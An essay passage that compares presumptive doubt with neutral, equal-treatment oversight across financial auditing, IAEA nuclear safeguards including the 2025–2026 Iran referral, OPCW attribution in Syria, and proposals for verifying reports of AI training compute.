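Starting from doubt also leads to false suspicion. Suppose 20 companies in 1,000 have fraudulent accounts, and a warning sign appears at 60% of the fraudulent companies and 20% of the honest ones, or 12 fraudulent companies and 196 honest ones. If extra work costs 1 and catching a fraud is worth 5 to the auditor, investigating is worthwhile when she thinks the probability of fraud is at least 20%. An auditor who starts from the true rate of 2% never investigates on this sign alone. An auditor who starts by assuming 20% investigates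 all 208 companies with the sign, about 16 honest ones for every fraudulent one. She spends 208 and gains at most 60.

The doubtful auditor loses in this example because she starts by assuming a fraud rate ten times the true one. If 200 of the 1,000 companies were fraudulent, the sign would appear at 120 of them and at 160 honest companies. Spending 280 could then gain 600.

An auditor who cares only about her own costs therefore does best with an accurate starting belief. But investors may lose far more from a fraud than she does. If catching one is worth 50 to them, they want extra work whenever the probability of fraud is at least 2%, so even at the true rate of 2% they would want her to investigate all 208 companies. An auditor who counts only her own gain of 5 will investigate them all only if she overestimates the risk. Presumptive doubt can thus make up for a weak motive, much as hostility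 does in Prendergast's model of officials. A bigger penalty for missing fraud could do the same without requiring a false belief.

The effect of an auditor's doubt on deterrence depends on how she responds to a warning sign. If her extra work exposes every fraud she investigates and clears every honest company, the detection rate is 0.6 and there are no false alarms. Every company has its accounts audited, so deterrence requires the loss from being caught to be at least 1.7 times the gain from cheating. If she treats the warning sign as proof, the false-alarm rate is 0.2 and the loss must be at least 2.5 times the gain. The trusting auditor ignores the sign, so it deters nobody.

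If an auditor's doubt deters fraud, she sees mostly honest accounts, and her doubt soon looks unjustified. A rule could commit her to keep doubting, but nobody can inspect her beliefs. An inspector can read her working papers to see which tests she ran and which inconsistencies she followed up. Rules about procedures, like the IAASB's, are therefore easier to enforce than rules about what to presume.

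### Which attitude predicts sceptical judgments

Quadackers and colleagues tested which view better describes how auditors behave. They studied 96 auditors, from seniors to partners, at the Dutch arm of one of the four largest accounting firms. The experiment measured the auditors' sceptical judgments and decisions about a client in two settings, one with a higher-risk control environment than the other. A control environment is the general conditions that keep a client's managers and staff in check.

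Quadackers and colleagues measured auditors' neutrality with the Hurtt Professional Skepticism Scale and their presumptive doubt with the Rotter Interpersonal Trust Scale, reversed so that a high score means low trust. Distrust predicted sceptical judgments and decisions better than neutral scepticism did, particularly in the higher-risk setting. Since auditing standards call for more scepticism when risk is higher, they conclude that the result supports presumptive doubt.

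That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A scale of distrust can be expected to predict distrustful judgments, and a more sceptical judgment isn't necessarily more accurate. In the example of 1,000 companies, the auditor who investigated 196 honest ones would have scored as highly sceptical. The auditors also held their attitudes before the study, so the more distrustful ones may have differed from the rest in other ways.

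The experiment measured judgments, so it doesn't show whether auditors who start from doubt deter fraud. Testing that would require comparing the accounts of companies whose managers expect such an auditor with those of companies whose managers expect a neutral one. The result may still help a firm that wants more sceptical staff on its riskiest audits, because it suggests which trait to look for.

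### When a stricter auditor says less

Detecting fraud is only part of an auditor's work. Often a manager hides nothing but wants a more flattering number than the auditor thinks is right. In *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma*, Matsuno (2025) studies how much the auditor should tell the manager about the number she would prefer. In this model, she knows from the start that he wants to report as high a value as possible.

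In Matsuno's example, the manager and the auditor have to agree on the value of an asset that rarely trades. The auditor has worked out a value between 1 and 9, and the manager considers every value in that range equally likely. He proposes a figure, and she accepts it if it is within 1 of her own. If she rejects it, he gets nothing and she loses 1. If she accepts it, she loses the square of the difference between the two figures.

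If she tells him nothing, he proposes 8, and she has to reject it three times out of four. Her average loss is 0.83. If she tells him her exact value, he proposes that value plus 1, because he knows she will barely tolerate it. Her loss is then always 1, so telling him is worse for her than saying nothing.

She does better by being truthful but vague. If she says only whether her value lies between 1 and 2, between 2 and 5 or between 5 and 9, he proposes 2, 4 or 8 respectively, and her average loss falls to 0.58. Matsuno shows that equal ranges are best in this example. With five ranges, each 1.6 wide, the manager always proposes 1 more than the bottom of the range. She accepts every time, and her average loss is about 0.25 by the model's formulas.

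Matsuno uses "independence" to mean how little the auditor loses by rejecting a report, which is closer to having no stake in the finding than to having no ties. A more independent auditor tolerates only smaller errors, but she may give the manager less guidance if he has a strong incentive to inflate his report. When her value is low, he has little to lose by gambling on a figure she may reject, so she has to use narrower ranges there. This lets her use wider ranges for high values, and the guidance lost there can exceed the guidance gained at low values.

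Early critics of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that created the PCAOB, complained that auditors had stopped giving guidance on complicated accounting questions. The PCAOB replied that auditors were allowed to give it. In Matsuno's model, permission alone wouldn't ensure clear guidance, because a strict auditor may choose to be vague.

The model could also explain why auditors give clean opinions to more than 99% of US public companies. Managers who fear a rejection may moderate their figures beforehand, so the auditor has nothing to reject. But lenient auditors would produce the same rate, so the rate can't show whether auditors are too trusting. Vagueness may also have drawbacks that the basic model leaves out. Matsuno notes that if managers could choose their transactions, they might favour ones that are easier to value generously.

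### Who checks the auditors

Auditors can also skimp on their work, so someone has to check them. Before 2002 the American profession relied on peer review, in which practising auditors examined each other's audits. The PCAOB's inspectors then took over the reviews of public company audits. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) treats the choice between the two systems as one between judgment and commitment.

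In the model, half the projects are bad, and an auditor who makes too little effort may give a bad one a clean opinion. A checker acting for investors can then spend resources to establish the truth, and the auditor suffers a loss if this exposes her mistake. A peer reviewer gets some private information about whether the opinion is wrong and then decides how hard to check. A government inspector has no such information but commits to a level of checking before the auditor starts work.

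A reviewer who knows only that an opinion is clean has little reason to check it, because clean opinions are usually right, and auditors foresee this. The reviewer can solve this problem by committing in advance to check, as the inspector can in the inspection game.

In a numerical example, the auditor's loss from exposure is 0.8 times her cost of effort, and investors' loss from a bad project is 0.8 times the cost of checking. With these values, the model's equations imply that an uninformed reviewer exposes 37% of wrong opinions, a committed inspector 48%, and a reviewer who always knows the truth 80%. The informed reviewer doesn't reach 100% because she still has to prove what she knows. Undetected failures occur in 27, 21 and 7 of every 100 audits, respectively.

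Gao and colleagues prove that investors prefer peer review only if the reviewers' information is good enough. In this numerical case, reviewers who know the truth just 5% of the time, and otherwise know nothing, serve investors about as well as committed inspectors when the cost of checking is included. They need to know the truth about 27% of the time to leave as few failures undetected as the inspectors do. Committed inspectors do comparatively better when checks are more expensive or when auditors respond more strongly to penalties.

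The comparison favors peer review because it assumes that reviewers act in investors' interests. Real reviewers may be lenient toward colleagues who could later review them, a possibility that Gao and colleagues leave to future research. Real inspectors also have some information of their own, since the PCAOB picks audits partly by risk and partly at random.

Evidence from actual inspections is mostly favourable. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, find that investors respond more strongly to companies' earnings news once public oversight begins, which suggests that they trust the figures more. Hanlon and Shroff (2022), in *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, judge that most studies point to better audits, though the boards have strong critics. These studies don't separate an auditor's fear of the next inspection from her concern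 about the later consequences of a bad result.

*PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort* (Liu and Matsuno, 2026) proposes a way to separate the two. The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. A firm can't influence which of its audits the inspectors choose. The board publishes any objections to an audit that the firm can't answer, but keeps criticisms of the firm's wider quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

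Audit firms with recent deficiencies also face closer scrutiny. A firm therefore has two reasons to work hard: the risk of a finding now and the wish to avoid closer scrutiny later. Liu and Matsuno call these static and dynamic deterrence. They plan to estimate both by comparing the audit hours of firms with clean and poor records, though hours are an imperfect measure of effort.

Their paper is a proposal and contains no estimates from real inspections, but it simulates two periods with illustrative numbers. High effort cuts the probability of a deficient audit from 60% to 20%. Under a uniform policy, the inspector detects and reports 27% of deficiencies. Under a policy that depends on a firm's record, the rate is 23% for firms with a clean record and 90% after a finding.

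The second policy uses about 3% less monitoring but raises effort by about 1%. Reported deficiencies fall by about 4%, partly because less monitoring finds fewer of them. Under the simulation's assumptions, actual deficiencies fall by only about 0.4%. The example shows that the threat of later scrutiny can replace some inspection now, but it gives little reason to expect a large improvement in audits.

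When auditors inspect a company more closely after finding a problem, being caught has worse consequences, so the company has more reason to keep its record clean. An auditor who doubts every company equally doesn't reward honest managers with lighter scrutiny. Under the American fraud standard, auditors were nevertheless supposed to set aside their past experience of a company. There is a good argument for that too, because a clean record may mean only that earlier auditors didn't look hard enough.

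## Weapons inspectors who must treat states alike

An accountant who distrusts a company can spend longer on its books. International weapons inspectors have less freedom to act on suspicion, because the states they inspect also write their rules and pay for their work. Many of these states insist on equal treatment. Some also want neutral reporting, in which inspectors state what they found without blaming anyone. The main dispute has been over equal treatment in nuclear inspections and over blame in chemical weapons inspections.

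### How nuclear inspectors check a state's accounts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't use their civilian nuclear material to make them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires each of these countries to sign an agreement with the agency. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the model for these agreements. Under it, inspections should detect in good time any diversion of significant quantities of material, and deter diversion "by the risk of early detection".

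The state keeps accounts for each area that holds nuclear material, such as a reactor or a fuel plant, and reports any change within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happens. Inspectors compare these reports with the plant's own records, take measurements and samples, and use seals and surveillance equipment to detect whether anyone moves material between visits.

The inspectors' technical result is the amount of material unaccounted for, with a margin of error. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should have 520 kg left, but inspectors measure 517 kg. Whether the missing 3 kg is alarming depends on whether the measurements are accurate to 1 kg or to 10 kg. The inspectors don't have to say who took the material, or whether anyone did, so this part of their work is almost purely neutral reporting.

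Routine inspections cover only agreed points in each plant. The agency gives at least 24 hours' notice for the most sensitive plants and a week for most others, but it may make some routine visits at random and without notice. If it considers a state's information inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection of other places. The state must agree to this, although in urgent cases the agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, can call on the state to give access without delay. A state can also reject individual inspectors.

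### What equal treatment costs

The model agreement limits routine inspections according to the type of plant and how much material it holds. A reactor, for instance, gets at most a sixth of a person-year of inspection annually. Below these limits, the amount of inspection depends on factors such as the form of the material and the quality of the state's accounting. Suspicion that a state wants a bomb is not one of the listed factors. The rules therefore treat every kilogram of a given material much alike, whichever state holds it.

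Allocating inspections strictly by declared material can leave a suspect state with very little inspection. Suppose the agency has 100 inspection days for two states. One holds 95% of the declared material and nobody suspects it. The other holds 5%, but there are good reasons to suspect it. The suspect state gets five days. If each day has a 2% chance of exposing a violation, the chance of detection is about 10%, so the loss from being caught must be about ten times the gain from cheating to deter a violation.

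With an even split of 50 days each, the chance of detecting a violation in the suspect state rises to 64%, and a loss of 1.6 times the gain is enough to deter it. In the trusted state, the chance falls from 85% to 64%, so the loss needed rises from 1.2 to 1.6 times the gain. This increase is small because the last 45 days of inspection there added little to the chance of detection.

The example exaggerates the effect of the real limits, which rise less than proportionally with the amount of material. If inspection days were proportional to the square root of the amount, the suspect state would get about 19 of the 100 days, and the chance of detection would be about a third. But the example also makes detection easier by assuming that the violation takes place somewhere inspectors visit.

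### Iraq and the problem of undeclared plants

For its first two decades under the model agreement, the agency concentrated on declared material at declared plants. An IAEA paper from that period describes the main goals of inspection as checking that a plant's records were correct and doing so on time. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had been running an extensive secret weapons programme. Part of it was close to the open research sites the agency had been inspecting, according to *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), an Office of Technology Assessment report for the US Congress. More inspection days at the declared sites would have done little to find it.

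Laura Rockwood, an IAEA lawyer from 1985 to 2013, argues in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that inspectors always had the legal right to look beyond a state's declaration. The model agreement covers all of a state's nuclear material, and its drafters rejected a proposal to limit inspections to what the state reported. Between 1991 and 1993, the Board confirmed that the agency must check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct.

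An early test came in North Korea in 1993. In a panel discussion, *The Politics of Safeguards* (Grossi, Khlopkov and Rockwood, 2015), Rockwood recalls that the agency found signs of undeclared material in environmental samples and combined this evidence with satellite images from the United States. When the Board backed the agency's request for a special inspection, it also accepted that the agency could use intelligence one state supplied about another.

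Special inspections are confrontational, so in 1997 the Board approved a more routine tool, the Additional Protocol. States that join this voluntary agreement give inspectors information on their whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and let them visit, at short notice, places that ordinary inspections don't cover. By 2015 it was in force in 124 countries.

The protocol also gives states a reason to be open. If the agency concludes that a state has declared everything, it can cut routine inspections there. Rockwood explains in an article for the Arms Control Association that an ordinary power reactor might need only one visit a year instead of four if the agency is confident that the state has no secret plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. That saves money for both sides and frees inspectors for other countries.

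### The dispute over the state-level concept

In 2005, the agency began using the term "state-level concept" for planning inspections around a state as a whole instead of plant by plant, using everything it knows about that state. At first it planned inspections this way only for states it believed had declared everything. In 2010 it announced plans to extend the approach to all states.

One argument for the change is that the number of nuclear plants was growing while the inspection budget was flat, so the agency wanted to move effort to where it would find more. Another is that targeting can improve deterrence, as in the example of the two states. Evidence from Gujarat supports this, since inspections that the pollution regulator chose reduced pollution more than random ones.

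Russia began to challenge the concept in 2012, although it had supported earlier reforms and, as a nuclear-armed state, isn't subject to these comprehensive inspections. It objected that the agency's staff might make subjective and political judgments about states, and other governments shared some of its concerns. Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, reports that Russia worried especially about information that states give the agency about other states' activities. Russian diplomats also knew that several senior staff who had guided the reforms came from US government laboratories and agencies.

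On the panel with Grossi and colleagues, the Russian analyst Anton Khlopkov made a more specific complaint about the agency's detailed 2011 report on Iran, which drew on intelligence from member states. He said he knew of two countries that had shared only some of what they knew. He also asked how the agency would apply past cooperation as a criterion. South Korean scientists had once enriched a small amount of uranium to roughly weapons grade without declaring it, and their country had faced no consequences.

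Selective tips can distort deterrence even if every one of them is true. Suppose two states are cheating, and only one has enemies with spy satellites. The tips will lead inspectors to that state, while the other is no more likely to be caught than before. If inspectors follow up the tips by taking inspection days away from the second state, it becomes even less likely to be caught. But if they ignored the tips, they would miss the first state's cheating and still not find the second's. A better remedy is to inspect every state enough that none can rely on its friends' silence to avoid being caught.

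False tips are easier to deal with, as long as inspectors treat them only as a reason to look. In an interview in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (Gevorgyan, 2026), the safeguards expert Tariq Rauf says the agency cannot independently verify intelligence, so it may ask questions based on a tip but needs further evidence to go further than that. In 2003 the agency looked for the nuclear programme that the United States accused Iraq of restarting, and correctly found no sign of one. The false accusation took inspection effort but didn't produce a false finding. The favourable finding didn't protect Iraq, which the United States invaded anyway.

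Russia's conduct suggests that it objects more to being unable to control the targeting than to the targeting itself. According to Hibbs, it gave the agency information about South Africa's nuclear weapons work in the early 1990s, and in 2002 it supplied evidence against the American claims about Iraq. In March 2026 its envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, told the state news agency TASS that inspectors should pay more attention to Western countries that publicly discuss acquiring nuclear weapons. That would mean targeting countries for extra inspections on suspicion, because of what their politicians say.

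The formal objection still stands. In *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, a Russian delegate told the treaty's 2026 review conference that the state-level approach remains an experiment until the agency's leaders submit a comprehensive report on it to the Board. He also asked for a presumption of innocence and for the agency to rely only on information it is willing to defend in open debate.

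It is reasonable for inspectors to presume a state innocent until they have proof of a violation, but they can still use evidence short of proof to decide where to visit. Equal treatment would then mean that the same evidence leads to the same visit in every country. States could check this only if the agency published its criteria, and a state that knew the exact criteria could try to avoid triggering them.

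The number of visits alone is a poor test of equal treatment. In 2016, when Iran was applying the Additional Protocol, inspectors made 25 short-notice visits there and 24 in Japan, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2017), a Washington think tank critical of Iran. The agency had already concluded that Japan had no undeclared nuclear activities, but had not concluded this about Iran. Japan also has a large nuclear industry, so the similar totals could mean either that inspectors treated nuclear material equally in both countries or that they gave too little weight to suspicions about Iran.

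### A finding that needs no proof of a breach

A state that is hiding something will try to keep inspectors from proving it. Under the model agreement, the Board can therefore report a state to the UN Security Council without showing that a diversion took place. It only needs to find that the agency "is not able to verify" that the state has diverted no material.

Under this rule, locking inspectors out can itself lead to a finding. If the Board needed proof of cheating, a state could cheat without being detected by keeping inspectors out. The rule therefore has much of the deterrent effect of adverse inference, without requiring the Board to assume anything about what is inside. It also raises the false-alarm rate, because an honest state may refuse access to protect military secrets or because a building is damaged. The agreement reduces this risk by requiring the Board to give the state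 every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

The Board has been much more cautious than the rule requires. It passed five resolutions from 2020 onward asking Iran to cooperate before it found Iran in breach in June 2025. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) bases that finding mainly on Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. The Board added separately that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, but it put off reporting Iran to the Security Council.

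The agency's Statute provides that the Board "shall report" non-compliance. An opinion piece, ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), counts three times the Board postponed the report, in September and November 2025 and March 2026. In June 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) repeated that the agency could not verify Iran's material and again left the timing open. The Board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the non-compliance finding.

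Delay leaves room for diplomacy, and a finding with broad support may carry more weight. But delay also weakens the deterrence that comes from early detection. According to the 2025 resolution, the undeclared sites belonged to a programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s, and Iran removed material or contaminated equipment from one of them in 2018. A government considering a secret programme could expect many years to pass before any formal consequence.

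### Iran after the June 2025 finding

The Board adopted the finding on 12 June 2025 by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying nuclear safeguards* (2025). On the same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on 13 June. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that they never saw it because Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. The United States soon joined the attacks.

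Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran's reasons included safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). In September 2025 the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume full inspections. The agreement stalled when Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions, according to Qazinform's *IAEA urges wider access in Iran as Tehran rejects new resolution*. Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025) reports that Iran formally cancelled the agreement after another critical Board resolution in November.

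Inspectors regained some access. According to a statement to the Board published by Iran Watch, the agency had verified every undamaged nuclear facility before a new war began on 28 February 2026. Since then, inspectors have visited the Bushehr power plant in June and September but none of the bombed sites.

The most important missing material is Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach the level of about 90% used in weapons. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg before the first attacks, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* adds that the agency believes more than 200 kg is still at one site, though the agency can't verify this.

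Iran accuses the agency of bias. Two days before the September 2026 vote, its mission in Vienna complained of "politically influenced reporting", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman told Iranian television that what the Board called non-compliance resulted from the American and Israeli attacks. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter.

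The American ambassador, speaking for the four states that had proposed the resolution, replied that "safeguards obligations are not optional". The Board had stressed in June that Iran could not suspend its agreement unilaterally. The agency has acknowledged that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but it still regards its lack of information as a serious concern.

The charge confuses two disputes. The finding of non-compliance came the day before the first bombs fell and concerned uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared, so the attacks can't have caused it. Iran has a better argument about the bombed sites. Its ambassador said safe access to them was "materially impossible", and if that is true, the attackers are partly responsible for the inspectors' inability to verify. Safety concerns don't explain as easily why Iran has also withheld updated reports on its material,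 although Iran may not know exactly how much survived.

Votes on the Board have also followed alliances. Russia and China opposed the resolutions of November 2025 and September 2026, and the United States and its European partners proposed the second. Like the South Korean case, these votes are a reason to doubt that the Board would be as strict with its members' allies. They aren't evidence that the inspectors' measurements are wrong, because the staff who collect the evidence and the governments that vote on it can be biased to different degrees.

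Iran's complaint about the attacks also shows a problem with neutral reporting. An inspectorate that only states facts about nuclear material has no role in condemning an air raid. But if it lists the bombed country's failings and doesn't condemn the bombing, it looks like the attacker's ally to that country. Inspectors need the state's consent to get in, so they can lose access over a reputation for bias, even if the reputation is undeserved.

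On 13 November 2026, AFP reported that the IAEA was proposing "incremental steps" to bring inspectors back to Iran (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Two days later, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions had been met. He suspected that the request was meant to show how well American weapons had worked (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026).

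This suspicion has some basis in the rules. The model agreement lets the agency give the Board specific information about a state's material if the agency's work requires it, and the United States sits on the Board. An inspection that located the uranium could help an attacker find it. Iran therefore has a reason to keep inspectors out even if it has diverted nothing, so its refusal is weaker evidence of a violation than it would be in peacetime. In October the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that his staff had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any damaged facility.

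The referral is unlikely to change Iran's calculation much. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Security Council imposed several rounds of sanctions. In 2026 Russia and China could veto new ones, and the earlier UN sanctions had already returned. Iran had also suffered two bombing campaigns. If a government expects attacks and sanctions whether or not it cooperates, a further finding adds little to what it expects to lose by cheating.

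### Chemical weapons inspectors who may name the culprit

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) reported under a stricter form of neutrality in Syria's civil war. Its fact-finding mission could establish that chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. A separate body, run jointly with the United Nations, could name those responsible. That body usually blamed Syrian government forces, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament. Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint body's mandate in November 2017, after it had held Syria responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April.

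This left the OPCW without a partner that could name the attackers in the cases it confirmed. Britain and 11 other countries called a special meeting of the OPCW's members (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*). The meeting's decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (OPCW, 2018), led to a new investigation team to identify those responsible in cases where the fact-finding mission had found that an attack was likely or certain. The decision passed by 82 votes to 24, and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, records 26 abstentions.

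Leaving the attacker's name out of a report can weaken deterrence considerably. Suppose outsiders would impose a loss of 40 on an attacker they could identify. If the report confirms the attack but leaves them unsure which of two enemies carried it out, they might impose 20 on each. The attacker then loses half as much, and may count its enemy's loss as a gain. Governments with good intelligence can identify the attacker themselves, but others may not believe them.

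Syria, Russia and Iran opposed the new mandate. In the Russian Embassy in Nepal's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018), Russia called it an attempt to politicise the organisation and deepen its divisions. In November 2018, members voted 82 to 30 to reject a proposal by Russia and China that Al-Bab's *Syria chemical attacks* (2018) describes as apparently aimed at obstructing the new arrangements. They also voted on the organisation's budget for the first time, according to Gulf Times' *Chemical arms body wins more funding*, and approved an increase that would partly pay for the new team. A review conference that ended soon afterwards failed to agree on a final document. The disputed points included the naming of culprits.

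Russia was right that the mandate would deepen the split, though its own opposition was part of the reason. The organisation lost its habit of deciding by consensus but gained money and the power to make more useful findings. When the team blamed Syria in its April 2020 report, Syria called the report misleading and Russia called it flawed. China thought naming culprits went beyond the chemical weapons treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons*. If investigators can work from samples and witnesses outside the accused state's control, such responses do less damage than a refusal of access would.

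Nobody knows whether the mandate has deterred any attack. In *OPCW resolution a crucial step towards identifying those behind chemical weapons violations* (2018), Amnesty International welcomed it as a signal to perpetrators that they would face justice, but it was expressing a hope on the day of the vote. Counting attacks before and after 2018 wouldn't settle the question, because the course of the war also affected how often anyone had reason to use chemical weapons. The earlier joint body could name culprits from 2015, which didn't prevent the attack on Khan Shaykhun but may have prevented others.

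The threat also depended on someone acting on the findings, and Russia could protect its ally Syria at the Security Council. Amnesty pointed out that the evidence could also be used in national and international prosecutions. Syrian officers may have thought this a remote danger while their government was secure. But the government that protected them fell in December 2024, and evidence that names individuals can still support a prosecution.

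## Checking reports of AI training runs and compute

An inspector cannot tell what a data centre's chips have been computing by walking through it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training an AI model for a harmful purpose takes the same hardware as training one for a useful purpose, and only the code and data need differ. But training a leading model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so researchers have proposed ways for an auditor to check a developer's account of what those chips did. Most of the designs are for treaties between rival governments, though a national regulator could use the same methods. The designs have mostly not been put into practice.

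Neutrality here mostly means equal treatment. If a random draw decides which chips or records to check, an auditor can't spare a friend or single out an enemy. The governments behind a treaty would hardly be neutral in other ways, since each would want to catch the other cheating and might also want to steal its models.

### What the developer reports

A model consists largely of numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them slightly over many steps so that the model's output fits the data better. A developer could report which chips it owns and, for each run, the amount of computation, the data, the settings, and the weights at various points during training.

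The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reports on who owns chips from reports on how the owners use them. Reports on ownership are less sensitive, because a rival would learn little of commercial value from a list of data centres but would get the product itself from a copy of a model's weights.

Reports on how compute is used would let an auditor check compliance with many kinds of rules, such as a limit on total computation, a ban on certain training data or a duty to test a model before release. The European Union's AI Act already singles out models trained with more than about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It relies on developers to report that figure, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026).

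Baker and colleagues argue that an auditor must establish four facts to be sure that no large-scale computing broke a rule: the declared work happened as described, it complied with the rules, the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and no large data centre is missing from the report. They define large-scale work as work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. They exclude smaller jobs, partly because checking them could mean intruding on ordinary people's computers.

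### Snapshots and repeated training

Shavit's design, which later proposals build on, combines records kept on the chip and at the data centre with a register of who owns each chip.

Software built into each chip would interrupt it at random moments, perhaps once every ten days on average, and copy the part of the model's weights held in its memory. The developer would store this snapshot. The chip would keep only a hash, a short code computed from the snapshot that practically no other data would produce, so the developer couldn't substitute different weights later. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew when the next snapshot was due could load harmless weights just before it.

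The developer must also keep a transcript of each run, with the settings, the data in the order it was used and periodic full copies of the weights. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, on site or at a neutral location. They compare serial numbers with the register, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer must supply a transcript showing how training produced the snapshot.

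Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original training, so the auditor picks a few short segments, each running from one saved copy of the weights to the next. The auditor repeats the training steps in each segment and checks whether the result is close to the saved copy at the end. The two won't be identical, because chips introduce small random differences. To protect the developer's secrets, the auditor does this on a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world, and only the verdict is released.

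The main unsolved problem is forgery. Shavit adapted the idea of repeating segments from "proof of learning", a method for showing who trained a model, and other researchers have found ways to defeat the original method. The problem would be harder under a treaty, because a government hiding a forbidden run would know the true transcript and might use more computing power to fake one than the training took.

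Shavit suggests two partial defences. One is to require the developer to record hashes of its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know what the snapshots will contain. The other is for the auditor to keep some of its tests secret, so that a forger doesn't know which tests a fake must pass. But secret tests make equal treatment harder to verify, because outsiders can't see whether the auditor applies the same ones to everyone. An auditor could reduce this concern by publishing hashes of its tests in advance and revealing the tests years later.

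Developers would pay for the pauses, for storing copies of the weights that may take up terabytes each, and for repeating the segments. Shavit gives no total but says developers would accept a 1% increase in training costs far more easily than a 20% increase. The design also needs chips with security features that many existing chips lack. Shavit knew of no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would cover only the chips that the developer lets the auditor monitor.

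### How many checks are enough

Suppose 2% of the many segments in a developer's declared logs break a rule. One random check misses the violation with probability 0.98, and 150 checks all miss it with probability 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 0.05. The auditor then has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad segment. By the deterrence condition, a developer that expects such an audit, with no false alarms, has no reason to cheat if the loss from being caught is at least 1.05 times the gain from cheating.

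The number of checks needed depends heavily on the share of bad segments but hardly at all on the total number of segments, so 150 checks work about as well on ten million segments as on a hundred thousand. If 0.2% of segments are bad, 150 checks have only a 26% chance of finding a bad one, and reaching 95% takes about 1,500.

These figures assume that each check is reliable. If a check detects a bad segment only half the time, 150 checks have a 78% chance of finding the violation. If the developer can forge transcripts that pass every time, no number of checks will find the violation.

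Shavit applies similar arithmetic to chips. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and uses about 4,000 of them for a year on a forbidden run. Each of those 4,000 has a 95% chance of saving a snapshot in any given month, so a randomly chosen chip has a 3.8% chance of holding recent evidence. Inspecting about 60 chips a year then gives a 90% chance of catching the run. For a run about one-thirteenth the size, the same chance would require 771 inspections.

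The same method gives a rough estimate of how many inspectors an international inspectorate would need. Shavit assumes 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, a leading chip in 2023. Catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world with 90% probability would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that requires 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

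Estimates of this kind soon go out of date. If the number of chips doubles, so does the number of inspections needed to find a run of the same size. Faster chips and more efficient algorithms also increase the number of inspections needed, because a forbidden run then uses fewer chips. The inspectorate can stay small only if it concentrates on the largest current runs and leaves older, smaller kinds of run unchecked.

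### Six layers of evidence

The inspectors in Shavit's proposal rely heavily on the chips' own records. Baker and colleagues also look for evidence elsewhere, and describe six kinds of check, which they call layers, that could work largely independently.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of what they computed | Attackers have often broken such features, and many hardware flaws are permanent |
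| Network taps | Devices copy some of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | The auditor checks whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence, perhaps for a reward | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
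| Interviews | Auditors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Governments gather evidence by spying | Other countries can't easily verify the findings |

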